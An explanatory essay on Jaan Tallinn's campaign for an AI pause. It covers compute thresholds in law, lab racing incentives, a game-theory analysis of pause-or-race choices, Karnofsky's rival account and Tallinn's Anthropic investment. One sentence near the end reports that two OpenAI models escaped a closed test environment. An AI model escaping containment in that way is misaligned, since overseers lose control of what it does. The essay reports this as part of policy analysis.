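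Governments did adopt compute thresholds, but to trigger safety and reporting requirements rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold matches Tallinn's figure, but that is not evidence that he supplied it, and the Commission had proposed the Act itself in 2021. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times Tallinn's figure, to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

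American states then took up part of the work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York's registration of large frontier developers is the closest match to anything Tallinn requested. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that registration had opened, more than three years after he hoped that Washington would register them all. None of these laws limits the size of the models a lab may train.

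A compute cap may also have become less effective. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so Biden's threshold would not have covered them. The labs are now arguing about what to limit. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills such as coding. He added that limiting only this measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be riskier. A cap on total compute would avoid that objection because it would count both stages. But labs could still get more capability out of each operation, and Tallinn's figure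 would have needed regular revision.

### From legislators to the public

FLI tried again in October 2025 with a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. On Manifold, Tallinn described it as saying that society and scientists should broadly agree before anyone rushes to build such a system. His summary is milder than the text, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Public support was a new condition. The statement also has no time limit, so FLI had evidently set aside Tallinn's 2023 argument against indefinite requests.

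Tallinn's own strategy moved in the same direction. He told Manifold in April 2026 that for a while he had talked to legislators, directly or through FLI, hoping to get the kind of rules other industries have. He said that effort "really hasn't gone far with this US administration" and that he was turning to popular demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act.

Tallinn had raised a similar idea three years earlier, when he told Chace's podcast that the public would grow more agitated and that the question was how to "cash out" that concern. He had since learned that concern alone was weak. He told Manifold that people in the West will say AI is bad if asked about it, but won't mention AI if asked what is bad. Most of those who do worry about AI think about their jobs. Some of his allies wanted to campaign on such issues and hope that safety would benefit. Tallinn thought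 people should instead say what they were actually worried about, while admitting that the other problems were real. He favoured public demonstrations of what AI can do, and a coalition that included more ordinary people, not just the self-selected group that had worried about AI so far.

Tallinn still hopes for government action. In a December 2026 BBC interview reported by Dina, he said AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". He said people could keep using current models during a moratorium, as the signatories had proposed in 2023. He also said the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction by stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. By his own 2023 argument, however, this intervention came at the wrong stage, because the model had already been trained.

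## Why the labs kept racing, in Tallinn's account

In April 2023 Tallinn thought the world was lucky that the heads of the leading labs took the danger of AI seriously, unlike LeCun or Ng, and he praised Sam Altman for speaking openly about it. He therefore did not blame the race on carelessness, and had to explain why worried people kept training larger models.

### Private worry and company incentives

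Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that companies are "nonhuman optimization engines" with incentives of their own, which makes them hard to lead. Their heads must satisfy conflicting demands. He sympathised with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who also had to answer to Google. Tallinn found the safety culture at Anthropic much stronger than at DeepMind or OpenAI, but thought such differences mattered little compared with the risk each lab was taking with everyone's lives.

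Labenz asked Tallinn about a leaked Anthropic document. As Labenz summarised the press reports, the company wanted to raise about $5 billion and train a model costing $1 billion, and it expected that companies which fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn said that, if accurate, this was strong evidence of a massive race between American companies "that is going to get us killed". A lab that believes it could never recover from falling behind will see even a short pause as very risky.

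Later that month he complained to Semafor of a "dissonance" between being privately concerned and publicly avoiding any step that would address the problem. Others have since described this private concern. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a researcher leaving Anthropic that September, who wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at the company, added that senior employees are generally the most concerned. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Marks listed "commercial incentives" among the reasons companies keep building more powerful models. Both men worked at Anthropic, so their accounts are better evidence about that company than about its rivals.

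### Anthropic's case for frontier models

Anthropic also had an argument for racing, and Tallinn referred Labenz to a 2022 FLI podcast in which two of the company's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, had explained it. They argued that larger models develop abilities that smaller ones lack, which limits what researchers can learn about safety from older models. More capable models are also easier to interact with, which helps the research. A company that wants to do the most useful safety work therefore needs to train frontier models itself.

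Tallinn called this "a genuine dilemma". He agreed that researchers can often do more useful work with the latest models, but he put the risk of each new generation killing everyone at 1 to 50%, and a finished model could also leak. He wondered how many generations a lab could safely train this way, and did not think anyone had given the trade-off enough thought.

Labenz pointed out that if the labs all stopped, they could study the models they already had. He concluded that Anthropic must feel forced to continue because others would. Tallinn said race pressure was only one of the explanations that fitted the evidence. In 2024 he told Manifold that developers almost immediately use advances in safety to make AI more capable. If he is right, a lab that builds frontier models for the sake of safety can add to the race through its safety research as well as its training runs.

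### The 2026 version

Three years after the letter, an interviewer on Manifold asked Tallinn why lab leaders who admitted the danger were still racing. He replied that no company can slow the race on its own, because one that slows down only takes itself out of the race while the others continue. He said Hassabis had once planned to avoid this problem by having DeepMind build a comfortable lead, stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. The plan failed after OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because people and ideas moved between the companies and kept them close together.

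Tallinn's word is the only evidence for this plan, but as a former DeepMind board member he was well placed to know. Scott Alexander had predicted the same difficulty in 2023, when he doubted that any lab could keep its lead long enough to use it. The account is also awkward for Tallinn because he had funded Anthropic, one of the rivals he blamed for the plan's failure.

Tallinn said that leaders might admit the risk not only because they believe in it but also because doing so helps them recruit. In his view, skilled staff understand that AI could get out of hand, so they are more willing to follow someone who acknowledges this. As evidence he cited Mark Zuckerberg, who ended up paying billions for talent at Meta, where LeCun had dismissed the danger. That is weak evidence, because Meta was also trying to catch up and might have paid as much anyway. But if Tallinn is right about recruitment,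 a leader's public worry is a poor guide to whether he would accept a pause. Tallinn was still fairly sure that many of the leaders meant what they said.

### Three kinds of race

Whether worried labs can stop depends on what each would gain by racing while the others paused. Suppose two labs each choose to pause or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how much one lab values each outcome, and the other lab has the same preferences.

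| Type of race | Both pause | Only I pause | Only I race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Deadlock | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

In the assurance game, a lab does best to copy its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 8 and racing 6, but if the rival races, pausing is worth only 1 and racing 4. The labs could therefore settle on either a joint pause or a race. If p is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is worth 1 + 7p on average and racing 4 + 2p, so a lab should pause, even if nobody forces it to, once it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pause.

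In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, because a lab that races gets 9 instead of 8 if its rival pauses, and 4 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both paused. A promise to pause is not enough, because a lab that believes its rival will pause gains by racing. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing brings the labs back to an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 3 makes pausing better whatever the rival does.

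In a deadlock, both labs prefer racing to a joint pause. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both race and 3 if both pause, so neither would sign an agreement to stop even if someone could enforce it perfectly. A government could still impose a pause for the public's sake, but only a penalty above 6 would make pausing the better choice in every case, and both labs would have reason to lobby against it.

Tallinn's central claim, that a lab which stops alone merely drops out, fits all three types. It says only that pausing alone is worse than racing together, and 1 is less than 4 in every row. His other statements are more informative:

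- In April 2023 he told Labenz that the letter called for a "time out", and that a short pause would give people confidence that they could pause. This is the reasoning of an assurance game, as is FLI's aim of making the worry common knowledge.
- His compute cap, and his statement in 2026 that no pause is feasible without government intervention, make most sense in a prisoner's dilemma.
- His report that most lab heads were privately sympathetic suggests that they were not in a deadlock, but it fits either of the other types.

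Hassabis's plan depended on having a lead. A lab far enough ahead might value pausing alone at 5 instead of 1, and in an assurance game it would then do better to pause even if its rival raced. As the rival caught up, that value would fall back to 1.

Anthropic's argument for frontier models is harder to classify. If its leaders want such models only because rivals have them, they should be satisfied with a credible joint pause. But if they think safety research cannot get much further without newer models, they will see less value in a pause and might prefer to race even though they are afraid.

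### Karnofsky's rival explanation

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In July of that year he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he "emphatically" rejected the idea that everyone wants to slow down but has to keep up with everyone else. He said too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. He thought Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who wanted to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly, mainly because fewer skilled people would be working on it.

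Karnofsky wants AI to advance more slowly and believes that only rules binding everyone could make the risk low. He and Tallinn therefore disagree less about what should happen than about what the other companies want. They also disagree on recruitment. Tallinn thinks leaders attract staff by acknowledging the danger, while Karnofsky expects a company to attract them by staying in the race. Both could be right, since some engineers want a cautious employer and others want to win.

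Some of what Tallinn has said supports Karnofsky. In 2023 he mentioned to Labenz, not very seriously, an alternative theory that the labs were "apocalyptic death cults". In 2026 he told Manifold that perhaps 10 or 15% of the people at the core of some big labs would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and that a fairly well-known researcher had told him not to worry because humans are a disposable species. The percentage is a guess, and even if it is accurate, these people are a small minority and may not decide what their companies do.

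The labs' behaviour alone cannot settle the disagreement, because one lab with deadlock preferences is enough to keep the others racing. Suppose Anthropic would join a pause but its rival would race regardless. Anthropic then gets 1 if it pauses and 4 if it races, so it races too. An observer would see two racing companies, just as in a prisoner's dilemma. The observer could tell the two cases apart only if someone offered the labs a joint pause they could trust, which the 2023 letter did not do.

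Karnofsky has an obvious conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and his theory makes it easier to justify working there. Tallinn has a stake in the same company but argues for a halt that would probably reduce its value. This makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that he understands the other labs better than Karnofsky does.

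### Tallinn's own money in the race

By April 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, according to Semafor. He said his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He told Labenz that he pitched himself to founders as someone who invested his own money, had no boss and could walk away from profits if that would do good. He would not, for instance, push for a defence contract if a founder felt uneasy about it.

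Tallinn had misgivings about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. He also said in the interview that "Plan A failed".

In 2024 he told Manifold that he tried not to accelerate the companies he invested in, and that he was therefore "always like a small investor". This is hard to reconcile with his leading role in Anthropic's $124 million first round. Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems". He also took part in the next round, of $580 million, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor contributed, so he may have owned only a small share. But the lead investor in a first round has more influence on whether a company gets started than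 "small" suggests.

It is also unclear whose money Tallinn displaced. The other investors in the first round included Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Both already cared about the dangers of AI. If he had not invested, people with similar concerns might have supplied the money. Or Anthropic might have raised less and grown more slowly, in which case his investment did accelerate the race.

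Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that he declined a board seat at Anthropic because he thought the conflict of interest would interfere with his work at FLI. He kept his shares, so part of the conflict remained. At the end of November 2026, shortly after the company went public, a Forbes.kz headline, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), credited Anthropic with making him a billionaire, although Semafor had already called him one in 2023.

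Tallinn does not seem to have gained much influence in return. When Hsu asked in 2024 whether he visited Anthropic and told Dario Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he did not try "because that wouldn't work". By 2026 he said that each investor had less of a voice as the board grew, and that it was hard to follow events without living nearby. He did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do.

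### China and the number of competitors

Tallinn answered the China objection by saying that China was not racing as hard as the American labs, which was accurate in April 2023. Baidu had shown a chatbot in March but did not open it to the general public until the end of August. China's internet regulator published draft rules for such services on 11 April, about a day before the interview.

The reply would not have applied to the much longer pause Tallinn wanted. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind since. Tallinn had partly foreseen this. He told Labenz that anyone looking two years ahead should start to consider China, and Europe too.

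He also had an argument that did not depend on what China did. Chace reports him saying that if a mass murderer was on the rampage and your family was certain to die, you still would not kill your family yourself. The comparison works only if building the AI means near-certain death. Tallinn's own estimate of the risk from the next generation of AI was lower, and a government that accepted it might still take the risk rather than let a rival build it first.

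His forecast of the number of competitors is harder to check. He guessed that about a dozen groups, or at least more than 10 and fewer than 100, would be able to attempt a GPT-5-type project within two years. If he meant ten times GPT-4's training compute, a dozen was probably a little high. Only a few companies, among them OpenAI and xAI, are thought to have trained a model that large by April 2025, though Google, Meta and others had the means. If he meant a model as capable as GPT-5, compute is a poor guide. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained the model underlying R1 with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Either way, the field grew well beyond the three companies he had put in the first tier, and having more labs makes it more likely that one will refuse to pause.

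By 2026 Tallinn described the race as a game with four players: the AI companies, the American government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. He thought the companies had little free will, because they had to keep releasing the best possible model to attract revenue and investment. He saw the American government as the most powerful player but deeply conflicted, since most of its economic advantage came from those companies. Chinese officials sounded reasonable to him, but he did not know what was behind their words. The rest of the world had most of the people and resources but was, he said, "asleep at the wheel". This account complicates his call for government enforcement, because if the American government fears falling behind China as much as one lab fears falling behind another, the governments need an enforceable agreement too.

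### Signs of restraint in 2026

Tallinn told Manifold in April 2026 that Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, then its most capable model, was the first serious counterexample to his view that companies would not regulate themselves. He said he had played no direct part in the decision. He hoped that one company's restraint would relieve the pressure on the others, as it should in an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the others would take advantage of that restraint.

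An earlier delay had already set a discouraging precedent. In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and the race sped up. The Mythos delay also came only after training, and a company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. In June, according to MyJoyOnline, Anthropic's Jack Clark told the BBC that Claude had written 80% of the code it was operating on.

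Tallinn was also encouraged that Dario Amodei and Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January, during a joint World Economic Forum conversation titled *The Day After AGI*. Hassabis said a slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei also preferred more time, but said an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals would be very hard to reach. Neither announced that his own company would slow down. If they were sincere, their remarks are good evidence against a deadlock between Anthropic and DeepMind, but Amodei was describing something like a prisoner's dilemma between countries.

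In July, Fortune (2026) reports, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and they signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. The letter partly closed the gap Tallinn had complained of in 2023, because senior people were now publicly supporting a remedy. But they were asking for the ability to slow down later, and their companies kept training new models. In December, Dina reports, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans did not keep AI under control.
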